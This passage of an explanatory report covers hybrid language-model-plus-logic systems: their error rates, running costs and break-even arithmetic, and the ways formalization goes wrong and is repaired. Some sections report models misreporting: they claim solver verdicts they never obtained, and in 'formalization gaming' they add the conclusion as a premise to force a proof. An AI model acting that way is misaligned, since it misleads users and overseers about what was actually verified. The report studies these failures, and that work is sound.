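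The model never did this when the tool reported an error. It did so 8.1% of the time when the tool reported success but returned no data, and 45.3% of the time when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. This matters for knowledge bases because a query that matches nothing normally counts as successful. Sethi and colleagues suggest having the database return an explicit "no matching record" error instead, but they did not test this.

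The study tested an instruction to write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. This reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Because every retrieval result in the test was unusable, the study does not show whether the instruction also makes the model reject good results. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) likewise found far fewer unsupported claims when models had to report their evidence in a fixed structure.

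A language model can also fail to use a correct result in its answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), language models ran a geochemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. They computed the right value about equally often whether the output appeared in the prompt or in a separate file, but they answered with that value less often when they had to look it up in the file.

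### Fewer errors or more answers?

Any system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Suppose employees ask 100 questions about the handbook. System A answers them all and gets 10 wrong. System B declines 40 and gets 1 of the other 60 wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 59 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 10% | 1.7% |

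Which one is better depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points, the scores are:

```
System A:  90 − 10c
System B:  59 − c
```

The two systems are equal when *c* is 31/9, or about 3.4. System A is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is lower than that. This might be true of questions about which form to use, because an employee would soon notice the mistake and could easily correct it. System B is better for a question such as whether Dana will be paid during leave, because a wrong "yes" could cost Dana months of wages.

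Most tests of language models set *c* to zero, so System A would win by 90 points to 59. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive to guess for some hallucinations.

If the personnel department answers the 40 questions that System B declines and makes no mistakes, employees receive 99 right answers and 1 wrong one. That is nine fewer wrong answers than with System A, but staff have to write 40 replies, or about 4.4 for each error avoided.

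System B makes 9 fewer errors than System A, partly because it answers fewer questions. If System A answered only 60 questions chosen at random, it would make about 6 errors instead of 10, so answering fewer questions accounts for 4 of the 9. System B avoids the other 5 because its answers are more reliable than a random selection of System A's.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a program that monitored GPT-4o-mini and withheld suspicious answers. The program withheld about a third of all answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced it to 37.1%, so most of the apparent improvement came from answering less. Under stricter scoring, the program was worse than chance at identifying wrong answers. Without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini had got 100 of the 186 withheld tasks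 wrong, while a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers.

By AWS's soundness measure, System B would score 99%, although it declined 40 of the questions.

### What can "no hallucinations" mean?

The phrase can be true only relative to the stored facts and the translation. LP-LM, for example, repeats false entries. Suppose Omar moved to part-time work last week and nobody has updated his record. Even if the query is right, the engine reasons correctly and a program prints the result unchanged, the manager will read that Omar can take parental leave, which is no longer true.

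A wrong query also gives the user a false answer presented as fact, even when every record is correct. Its result may contain only stored facts, so it is not a hallucination by Sarabadani and colleagues' definition. LinkQ, which forces a language model to answer by querying a knowledge graph, has this weakness. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that LinkQ wrote far more accurate queries than GPT-4 alone, but was not accurate enough on some types of question.

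A developer can honestly make a narrower promise, that every statement in a reply either is a stored entry or follows from stored entries by stored rules. To keep this promise, a program has to print the engine's result, and the reply has to leave out anything the language model adds from memory. A reply about Omar could also show the query in plain words and the date of his record, so the manager could notice a misread question or an outdated entry.

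## Are these systems cheaper to run?

A hybrid system can cost far less per question than a large language model, mainly because a much smaller model may be able to do the translation. But a company has to pay for the knowledge base before it saves anything. If a small model could answer the questions unaided, adding an engine saves almost nothing.

Most companies rent language models and pay by the token, with one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and another for those it writes (output). The table shows prices in US dollars per million tokens. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* in November 2026 and the GPT prices from OpenAI's list in September.

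| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra, and Haiku costs an eightieth as much as Fable. Output costs five times as much as input for every model, so long written reasoning is expensive.

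### Where the savings come from

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, had models with fewer than 15 billion weights translate PrOntoQA problems for the solver Z3. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect, and the amount of computation fell significantly. They also checked a common rule of thumb for the arithmetic a model performs and found it accurate to within 10%:

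```
operations ≈ 2 × active weights × total tokens
```

A language model performs about two operations per token for each active weight, meaning each weight it uses to process that token. A model with 8 billion active weights therefore performs about 8 trillion operations to process 500 tokens. A model with 70 billion performs about 210 trillion to process 1,500 tokens, or about 26 times as many. The savings from using a smaller model and from processing fewer tokens multiply.

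The small model still has to translate the problem correctly for the solver. CodeLlama-13B with a solver got 20.0% of hard zebra puzzles right, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4o using chain of thought (He and Wang), but a system that fails on four out of five puzzles is not good value even if it is cheap to run.

Translations can be very short. *Moxia* (2026) describes a system in which a 7-billion-weight model rewrites a mathematics problem as a single formal line. In August 2026, the system used 280 to 300 tokens per query, including the prompt. A Qwen model of the same size wrote 500 to 1,500 tokens when it solved the same problems with a chain of thought. Moxia saves some of these tokens by returning no answer when its confidence in a translation is low, instead of trying again.

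Models trained to reason at length write far more tokens. In *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14,698 tokens per physics problem, while DeepSeek-V3, which had less training in long reasoning, averaged 4,035.

Some tasks require long reasoning however the model is prompted. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model of language models to prove that, on three tasks, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. One of the tasks is to decide whether a path of links connects two points. The leading models they tested needed reasoning that grew at roughly this rate, and failed when limited to less.

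A manager might ask whether Omar reports, directly or through others, to the finance director. If the reporting lines are in a database, the query is as short for 50,000 employees as for 50. If they are in the user's message, the language model has to translate them all into logic, so its output grows with the input.

Running the solver costs very little on problems like these. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports solver times of a few milliseconds per problem. After 1,550 free hours a month, Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container, a rented space on an ordinary computer where programs can run. At that rate, ten milliseconds cost about $0.00000014. But Anthropic bills each container for at least five minutes. A company that had used up its free hours and opened a new container for every question would pay $0.0042 each time, far more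 than a short translation by Haiku costs. It would do better to keep one solver running.

### What the engine adds to the bill

Many techniques that make translation more reliable use extra language model calls. LINC translates each problem ten times, and the AWS service has several models translate every answer. A developer can run these translations in parallel to limit the delay, but still pays for all of them.

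Retries quickly bring diminishing returns. In He and Wang's study, GPT-4o wrote Prolog programs to solve arithmetic problems. The second attempt added 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the next eight together added only 8. For 80 of the 1,319 problems, none of the ten programs ran, so a customer would have paid for ten attempts and received no answer.

Checking a proof step by step costs still more. On problems where "uncertain" was a possible answer, the models in Canoğlu and Qara's tests proposed an average of 4.4 steps. Each step needs a separate language model call to translate it and a separate run of the theorem prover. Including the call that writes the proof, that averages more than five language model calls per problem, before any retries. Canoğlu and Qara suggest translating each problem once and reusing the result for all its steps.

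Users also have to wait for these calls. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, a hybrid system built on Gemma, a small open model from Google, took an average of 10.88 seconds and 584 tokens per problem, compared with 17.40 seconds and 1,155 tokens for a system that had Gemma answer five times and took a vote. A company that asks only once would save less time and fewer tokens. The hybrid was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than Gemma answering directly. On a separate test of 12 problems, the Gemma hybrid solved two and was slower than both voting and answering directly. A hybrid built on Qwen, another model, solved all 12 and was faster than voting, but it used more tokens.

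### When does a hybrid pay for itself?

Suppose building the knowledge base costs *K*, and each question costs *c1* with the language model alone and *c2* with the hybrid. After *N* questions, the language model has cost *N* × *c1* and the hybrid *K* + *N* × *c2*. The two totals are equal when

```
N = K / (c1 − c2)
```

If *c2* is not below *c1*, the hybrid never pays for itself.

Suppose someone spends 50 hours at $60 an hour writing and testing the rules for the parental-leave handbook, so *K* is $3,000. A language model that answers alone reads 3,000 tokens (the relevant pages, the employee's record and the question) and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. A model that only translates the question into a query reads 1,500 tokens, mostly the vocabulary and a few examples, and writes 100. A program then prints the solver's result. To check a finished answer, the system translates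 it three times, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 200 each time.

| Arrangement | Cost of 1,000 questions | Questions to break even against Opus alone | Questions to break even against Haiku alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 answers alone | $32.00 | – | – |
| Haiku 5.5 answers alone | $0.80 | – | – |
| Haiku 5.5 translates and a solver answers | $0.20 | 94,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 answers and a solver checks | $1.55 | 99,000 | Never |

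A software provider that handles 10,000 handbook questions a day would recover its $3,000 in under ten days by replacing Opus with Haiku and a solver. Almost all of that saving comes from the switch to Haiku. If Haiku were accurate enough without the solver, adding the solver would save only 60 cents per 1,000 questions, and the provider would need 500 days to recover the $3,000.

Having a solver check Haiku's answers always costs more than using Haiku alone. The reason to pay for the checks is to avoid errors. If correcting one wrong answer takes an hour of staff time, that hour costs as much as 1,875 answers from Opus.

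Opus is also cheaper when many people ask about the same pages. Anthropic can briefly store the unchanging part of a prompt, and charges a twentieth of the normal input price each time Opus 5.5 rereads it. If 2,800 of the 3,000 input tokens came from storage, 1,000 answers would cost about $21, not counting the small charge for storing the text. The break-even point would rise from 94,000 to about 142,000 questions.

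The formula also leaves out upkeep. If maintaining the knowledge base costs *m* a month and employees ask *q* questions a month, the hybrid breaks even after this many months:

```
K / ( q × (c1 − c2) − m )
```

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each ask five questions a year, and somebody spends two hours a month keeping the rules current. Replacing Opus with Haiku and a solver would save about $13 a month, but the upkeep would cost $120, so the hybrid would lose money even against an expensive model. Employees would have to ask about 3,800 questions a month for the savings to cover the upkeep alone.

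### Measured costs of building and querying

Most published figures for build costs are for knowledge graphs that a language model extracts from documents. The systems that use these graphs retrieve facts from them and have no inference engine, but many hybrids also have to pay for extracting facts.

The cost varies widely with the method. *RAGU* (2026) puts the cost of building a graph from 100,000 documents at about $10,000 with Microsoft's GraphRAG and GPT-4o, and roughly $100 with its own compact model. The larger figure is a rough estimate based on 40,000 tokens per document. At Luna's prices, those four billion tokens would cost between $400, if all were input, and $2,000, if all were output. *UniGFM-RAG* (2026) reports a method that needs about 4,800 tokens per document. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), building an index with an 8-billion-weight model cost about $1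 per dataset, and models of different sizes could then use the same index to answer questions.

Once built, a knowledge graph can make each question cheaper to answer, because a few relations take up less of the prompt than whole passages. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) measured an average of 875 tokens of retrieved material per question with a graph and 2,814 with text. Extracting the graphs from 51 million characters of text cost €72.26, or about $83 at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro.

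At Fable 5.2's input price, the 1,939 tokens saved per question are worth about 1.6 cents, so the extraction pays for itself after about 5,400 questions. At Haiku 5.5's price, that takes about 428,000 questions. Both figures assume equally good answers and exclude the nearly three hours it took to train the network that reads the graph.

Other graph systems cost more per question than the language model alone. In *CausalRAG2* (2026), a plain answer from the language model cost $0.000078 and took 0.354 seconds. GraphRAG's local search, which looks at the part of the graph near the question, cost $0.00051 and took 1.306 seconds. With no savings per question to recover the cost of building the graph, only better answers could justify using it.

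GraphRAG's global search, which uses summaries of the whole graph, can be much slower. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) measured about 196 language model calls and 42.8 seconds per question, while the other systems it compared made one or two calls. The global search also gave the most complete answers. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) therefore compares the total tokens used for building and querying with the quality of the answers, and includes cheaper search methods that use no graph.

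*ReaComp* (2026) shows the clearest saving from a symbolic program. It uses AI coding agents to write solvers once for a family of program synthesis tasks, which require finding a program that fits given examples. One solver completed 80.4% of the tasks without further use of a language model. When the system called a language model only for tasks the solvers had failed, it used 43.5 million tokens instead of 68.0 million and kept the best accuracy, 93.9%. This works because the tasks are similar enough for one program to handle many of them, as questions about a single leave policy might be.

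### Changing a fact without retraining

Changing Omar's working hours in the knowledge base takes one edit. The company would have to retrain a language model to put the same change into its weights. OpenAI charges $100 per hour to train o4-mini, a model from 2025, but it is closing this training service, which no longer accepts new users.

However, few companies would teach a model their staff records this way. Most would put Omar's current record in the prompt, where it is just as easy to update. Avoiding retraining is a good reason to keep facts outside the model, but ordinary documents offer the same advantage.

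A knowledge base is more useful when one change affects many answers. If the company raises the minimum service from 12 months to 18, it edits one rule. In a collection of documents, an old guide for managers might still list 12, and a search could retrieve it.

A graph extracted from documents loses some of this advantage, because someone has to extract the facts again whenever a document changes. *RAGU* estimates that GraphRAG with GPT-4o costs $0.10 per document, so a company that revises 1,000 documents a month would pay about $100 a month, plus the cost of checking the new entries.

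### Filtering text before the model reads it

Symbolic knowledge can also save money by reducing how much text the language model has to process. *Unlocking biochemical reactions from scientific literature and patents* (Bobach, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the company Digital Science built to fill a database of enzyme reactions. Some of the patents it processes are more than 100 pages long, and only a few paragraphs describe a reaction.

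The system uses 13 ontologies to label chemicals, proteins, species and units in the text. It then replaces the names with their labels, so "aspirin inhibits COX-2 in humans" becomes "[chem] inhibits [protein] in [species]". A small classifier picks out the paragraphs that describe reactions, and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the details from only those paragraphs. Replacing the names raised the classifier's score from 91% to 96%.

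Programs then reject any name that does not appear word for word in the source paragraph. They also try to match the atoms in the starting materials with those in the products and discard reactions in which a starting material has no match.

Bobach calls the savings "massive" but doesn't quantify them. If one paragraph in 20 describes a reaction, the language model processes about 5% of the text, and its input cost falls by about 95%. The filter can also lose relevant text, because Gemini never receives a paragraph that the classifier wrongly rejects. The system uses the ontologies as labelled vocabularies, and no inference engine draws conclusions from them. The example therefore supports using symbolic knowledge to save money but provides little evidence about the cost of reasoning with it.

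### What happens as models get cheaper?

Language models have become much cheaper, though not steadily. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, notes that the input price of Anthropic's small models had risen from $0.25 per million tokens for Claude 3 Haiku to $0.80 and then $1. Haiku 5.5 now costs $0.10. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, however, its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. The drop from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is therefore closer to eightfold than tenfold. Among the larger models, the price of Opus fell from $15 for version 4.1 to $4 for version 5.5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a cut from $10 to $8 between the last two versions of Fable.

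How this affects the break-even point depends on who builds the knowledge base. Let *H* be the cost of people's work, *B* the number of tokens a language model uses to build it, *s* the number of tokens saved per question and *p* the price of a token, treating all tokens as equally expensive for simplicity. Then

```
N = ( H + pB ) / ( ps ) = H / ( ps ) + B / s
```

The token price cancels out of the second term. If a language model builds the whole knowledge base, cheaper tokens reduce the building cost and the savings by the same proportion, so the break-even point doesn't change. But the first term grows as the price falls. In the handbook example, the whole building cost is staff time, so cutting the prices of both Opus and Haiku tenfold would raise the break-even point from 94,000 questions to 943,000.

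Longer reasoning offsets lower prices per token. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes twice as many tokens, its answers cost the same as before, so having it write a short translation instead still saves as much.

Improvements in small models matter more than either effect. Once Haiku can answer a company's questions as reliably as Opus, the alternative to the hybrid costs $0.80 per 1,000 questions instead of $32, and the break-even point rises from 94,000 questions to 5 million without any change in price. Better models can also reduce *H* by drafting the kind of rules that Cyc's staff wrote by hand for decades. Somebody still has to check the drafts, and lower token prices don't reduce the cost of that person's time.

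## Why does translation into logic go wrong, and what repairs it?

A valid proof from an unfaithful formalization is still a wrong answer. Suppose the handbook's rule began with "only" instead of "every": "Only full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are entitled to parental leave." This sets a minimum requirement but doesn't promise leave to everyone who meets it, because the company might also require three months' notice. A language model could easily miss the difference and reverse the rule:

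```
Faithful:  ∀x ( Entitled(x) → Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ months(x) ≥ 12 )
Reversed:  ∀x ( Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ months(x) ≥ 12 → Entitled(x) )
```

A prover given the reversed formula concludes that Dana is entitled to leave, although the new wording doesn't settle whether Dana is. It returns "unknown" for Lee, although the new wording excludes contractors such as Lee. Both answers are wrong, but the program runs without an error message and every step of the proof about Dana is valid.

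### Common translation errors

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists the main kinds of translation error. Many of these categories come from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by human students, so people make these mistakes too. One is reversing a rule's direction. The table shows others, with examples from an office handbook.

| Error | Original text | Faulty formula | What the faulty formula means |
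|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | Contractors are not employees | ∃x ( Contractor(x) ∧ ¬Employee(x) ) | At least one contractor is not an employee |
| Wrong connective | Contractors are not employees | ∀x ( Contractor(x) ∧ ¬Employee(x) ) | Everyone is a contractor and nobody is an employee |
| Wrong scope | If anyone is on leave, the office needs cover | ( ∀x OnLeave(x) ) → NeedsCover | If everyone is on leave, the office needs cover |
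| Wrong predicate | At least 12 months' service | monthsInCurrentJob(x) ≥ 12 | Time in earlier jobs at the company doesn't count |
| Dropped condition | Every full-time employee with at least 12 months' service is entitled | ∀x ( Employee(x) ∧ months(x) ≥ 12 → Entitled(x) ) | Part-time employees are entitled too |

In one problem that Kim and colleagues examined, the question was about "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, translated the relation as "Adores", so the logic described Max as an admirer instead of the designer.

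*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing the vocabulary from translating sentences with it, two tasks that many studies mix together. "Adores" is a vocabulary mistake, while a reversed rule is a translation mistake that can occur even when the words are right. GPT-3's faulty CycL sentence had both kinds of mistake.

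Complicated sentences cause more trouble. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Translate*, found that GPT-4o's translations became much less accurate as the logic grew more complex. One of their examples is "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days." A faithful version is:

```
∃d ( toured(d) = Sales ∧ toured(d+1) = Sales
     ∧ ∀e ( toured(e) = Sales → e = d ∨ e = d+1 ) )
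```

GPT-4o translated the part about two consecutive days correctly. For "on no other days", it wrote a condition that is always true, so the solver would accept a schedule with tours of Sales all week.

Swapping two quantifiers can also make a statement trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. The theorem requires one point *x* where the function is at least as high as at every other point *y*. With the quantifiers swapped, the formula requires only that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as high, which is always true because *x* can be *y* itself. The proof assistant Lean accepts both versions as well formed. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19% of the formalizations from a leading system had changed the meaning.

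### When premises contradict each other

The faulty connective in the table does the most damage. If nobody is an employee, then Dana isn't one, which contradicts the staff records. A prover can then derive anything, including leave for Lee:

```
1. Employee(Dana)                     from the staff records
2. ¬Employee(Dana)                    from the faulty rule
3. Employee(Dana) ∨ Entitled(Lee)     from 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is
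4. Entitled(Lee)                      from 2 and 3
```

The same four steps would prove any other statement, including that Lee is *not* entitled. Testing both the claim and its denial reveals the contradiction, but not which formula caused it.

The original text can also be at fault. One story in FOLIO, the set of expert-written logic problems, has the premises that James works in the lab and that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. Kim and colleagues found contradictory premises in seven of the 203 FOLIO problems they used, and a wrong official answer in an eighth. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports significant errors in the reference translations of FOLIO and of MALLS, another dataset of sentences paired with formulas. A test may therefore mark a faithful translation as wrong.

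### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Contracts leave out background assumptions too. The labels in ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements, record whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The original labels follow a reader's interpretation of the contract. For *Know Your Limits*, a study from June 2026, annotators relabelled 400 examples according to strict entailment, and 109 labels changed. Of these, 71 moved from "entailment" to "neutral", meaning that the text neither proves nor disproves the statement.

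In one of the neutral examples, a clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though many readers would accept it anyway. Even trained annotators found such cases difficult. Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

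The study then tested five language models on 610 examples, including new ones that supplied a missing assumption. Each model answered once directly and once after translating the text into logic. Z3 also computed a verdict from each model's formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Language model | Direct answer | Model's verdict from the formulas | Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
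| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%, so Z3 added little or nothing with the last three models. This is partly because many of their programs were unusable. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's still gave no valid result. Z3 also returns "neutral" whenever the formulas lack a necessary assumption, while a language model tends to supply the assumption itself.

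Claude's result is harder to explain. None of its programs were invalid, and the study's breakdown of Z3's wrong verdicts adds up to only 12%. That would put Z3's accuracy at 88%, above Claude's own 83.0%, so the study doesn't settle whether the solver or the model did better in Claude's case.

*Know Your Limits* prompted models to run the Z3 solver on the formulas and report the verdict. The models often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as if they had run it, but when the researchers ran the code, Z3 returned "neutral". The paper calls this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if its invalid programs are excluded. As with the narration gap, the remedy is to have an ordinary program report the solver's verdict.

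A model asked to write out the missing assumptions may invent some. For example, one contract clause required each party to return materials on request. The translation added premises about permissions and about obligations that continue after the contract ends, neither of which was in the clause.

The study proposes a safer approach, in which a solver finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question and shows them to a lawyer. If Dana's record listed a 40-hour week instead of "full-time", the system could report that Dana qualifies if 40 hours counts as full-time. The personnel manager would then accept or reject that assumption. The researchers have not tested this idea.

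### Do models change the premises to get a proof?

A model that writes both the premises and the proof could change the premises until the proof works. In April 2026, Kim and colleagues looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They call it "formalization gaming" and define it by its effect, as any unfaithful translation that allows a proof a faithful one would not. The models wrote their premises and proofs in Lean, which accepts any premises the model declares.

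In the main tests, one model wrote everything in a single pass. Kim and colleagues put pressure on it by telling it which answer to prove, running each problem once with "true" and once with "false". They sometimes added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer. After Kim and colleagues excluded faulty problems, a model proved both answers for at most four of the FOLIO problems in any condition.

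They also examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass tests and judged that 29 came from unfaithful translations. The share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it, so pressure may make gaming more likely, but the numbers are small.

The problem remained in another test that separated the two tasks. One call to the model translated the text into formulas, and a second wrote the proof, with instructions not to alter the formulas. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but some of its translations were unfaithful.

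DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 handled one problem differently. The premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting medals won in the host city with medals won at the Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but could not complete the proof, then added the conclusion as a premise. It still answered "uncertain".

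A simple program can catch GPT-5's addition by comparing the formulas before and after the proof. That comparison doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's change, and Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the translations, missed it too. DeepSeek-R1's answer matched the official one, "true", so the mistake didn't lower its score. The study found that gaming was rare, but its checks may have missed other cases like this. A prover such as Prover9 or Z3 can't add premises of its own, but it would still accept DeepSeek-R1's translation.

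### Building formulas from simple parts

Sending error messages back to the model mainly fixes programs that don't run, so errors in meaning require other methods. Ni and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AR-LSAT, the law school puzzles. Without repairs, 87.8% of its programs ran and the system answered 36.1% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 45.7% with up to two rounds of repair, but only 36.5% with up to three, even though 97.8% of the programs then ran.

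Ryu and colleagues built CLOVER, which translates sentences one at a time, starting with the simplest part of each. For the tour schedule, it could first translate "The Sales division is toured", then add "on two consecutive days", and then "and on no other days". At each later step, the model only has to extend a formula it has already written.

CLOVER produces several candidate formulas for each sentence and uses a solver to compare them. It can then choose from the largest group of logically equivalent formulas, but Ryu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes repeats a mistake, so the largest group can be wrong.

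CLOVER's other method looks for a situation in which two candidate formulas give different results. If one formula requires at least 12 months' service and another more than 12, the solver might produce an employee with exactly 12. The language model then judges whether this employee's case fits the original sentence, which is easier than judging two abstract formulas. CLOVER discards the formula whose result differs from the model's judgment.

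With GPT-4o, CLOVER answered 62.8% of the AR-LSAT questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for Logic-LM, the 2023 pipeline. On ZebraLogic, the scores were 75.4% and 45.4%. Both systems used a chain of thought when the solver could not run the translation.

CLOVER scored 53.3% on AR-LSAT even without its two main techniques, so about half of its improvement there came from other changes. Building up the formulas alone raised accuracy to only 55.0%, and comparing candidates by equivalence alone raised it to 54.6%, but using both raised it to 61.9%. On ZebraLogic, building up the formulas alone raised accuracy from 45.4% to 70.0%. Most of CLOVER's remaining errors on AR-LSAT came from outside sentence translation, for example from the earlier step that chooses the vocabulary.

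### Discarding programs without a single answer

Ni and colleagues' Draft-and-Prune system generates multiple programs for each question, discards those that don't produce exactly one answer, and takes a vote among the rest. Discarding matters much more than voting. With GPT-4 and 20 programs per question, voting alone scored 45.1% on AR-LSAT, compared with 78.4% for the full method. Without discarding, going from 10 programs to 20 added less than one percentage point because many of the extra programs were also faulty.

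A wrong program can still have exactly one answer. Of the 51 questions that the system got wrong with GPT-4, no program survived for 19, and only wrong programs survived for 16. For the other 16, at least one correct program survived but was outvoted.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With GPT-4o, it used about 125,000 tokens per question, roughly three times as many as 20 separate chains of thought. It helps stronger models less. With ten programs per question, Draft-and-Prune raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 83.0% to 93.8%, but Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model, scored 95.7% with a chain of thought and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune.

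### Testing formulas on concrete cases

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) introduces Semantic Self-Verification, a method that tests each formula on examples. For every rule, the language model writes one case that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid. The solver then checks that the formula gives the expected result for both.

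One exam question includes the rule that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A translation that mistakenly uses "some" instead of "all" requires only that there be at least one type they don't both repair. To test the translation, the model gives a case that the rule forbids, in which both repair televisions. The solver finds that the faulty formula allows this case, so the test fails and the model tries to correct the formula.

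The method could also catch the reversed handbook rule. "Only full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are entitled" means that a contractor cannot be entitled, but the reversed formula allows a contractor to be entitled.

With GPT-4, the system answered 71.3% of the AR-LSAT questions correctly, compared with 55.7% without repairs and repeated attempts. It also marks an answer as verified if every test passes and the program meets some basic conditions, such as returning a single answer. On AR-LSAT it verified 21.7% of the answers, or about 50. Of these, 94% matched the official answers, and all of them did after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the dataset. With so few cases, the true error rate for verified answers could still be as high as about 6%.

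The share of answers verified depends on the test and the model. GPT-4 verified 75.2% on ProofWriter, which has simpler sentences, while GPT-3.5 verified none on AR-LSAT.

Five wrong answers passed verification with GPT-3.5. In one, the model used a single property for both "nice" and "kind", and no test case included someone who was one but not the other. A larger set of test cases could have exposed the error.

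### Translating back and comparing

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a step to the kind of back-translation that VeriTrans uses, so that a solver can compare two formulas. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into logic again. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, as in Sun and Meel's training method.

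If the formulas differ, a language model is given both English versions and both formulas to identify which translation went wrong first. The system redoes that translation and any that follow it, up to three times. A more precise diagnosis could also help people correct translations. *FormalRx* (2026) points out that existing methods for judging formalizations don't identify where an error is or what caused it. It provides a test set of 7,030 faulty mathematical formalizations, each with the type and location of the error and a corrected version.

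Amrollahi and colleagues tested their method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The table shows the percentage of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent.

| Rules | Language model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 |

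GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors. It attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, mainly because it was prompted to check that translation first. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations instead, the final figures rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

These increases overstate how many formulas the system corrected. In 55% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, Claude blamed the last translation. Redoing that translation changes only the formula used for comparison, not the one a company would store.

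A small human check supports this reading. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing whether they had passed the comparison. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful, and so were 8 of the 11 that failed. The four unfaithful formulas each had only a small mistake. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to look at the formula again but not good evidence that it is wrong.

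Amrollahi and colleagues also had a small language model compare each rule with its back-translation. The model flagged a change of meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed as for those that passed. But it also flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, in some cases probably because it misinterpreted legal wording.

No repair method worked for 26 of the rules. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and others had exceptions or nested conditions. The translations also often lost thresholds that depend on another condition, such as a handbook's requirement of 12 months' service for full-time staff and 18 for part-time staff.

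### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

The reversed handbook rule would pass this test:

```
Handbook:         Only full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are entitled.
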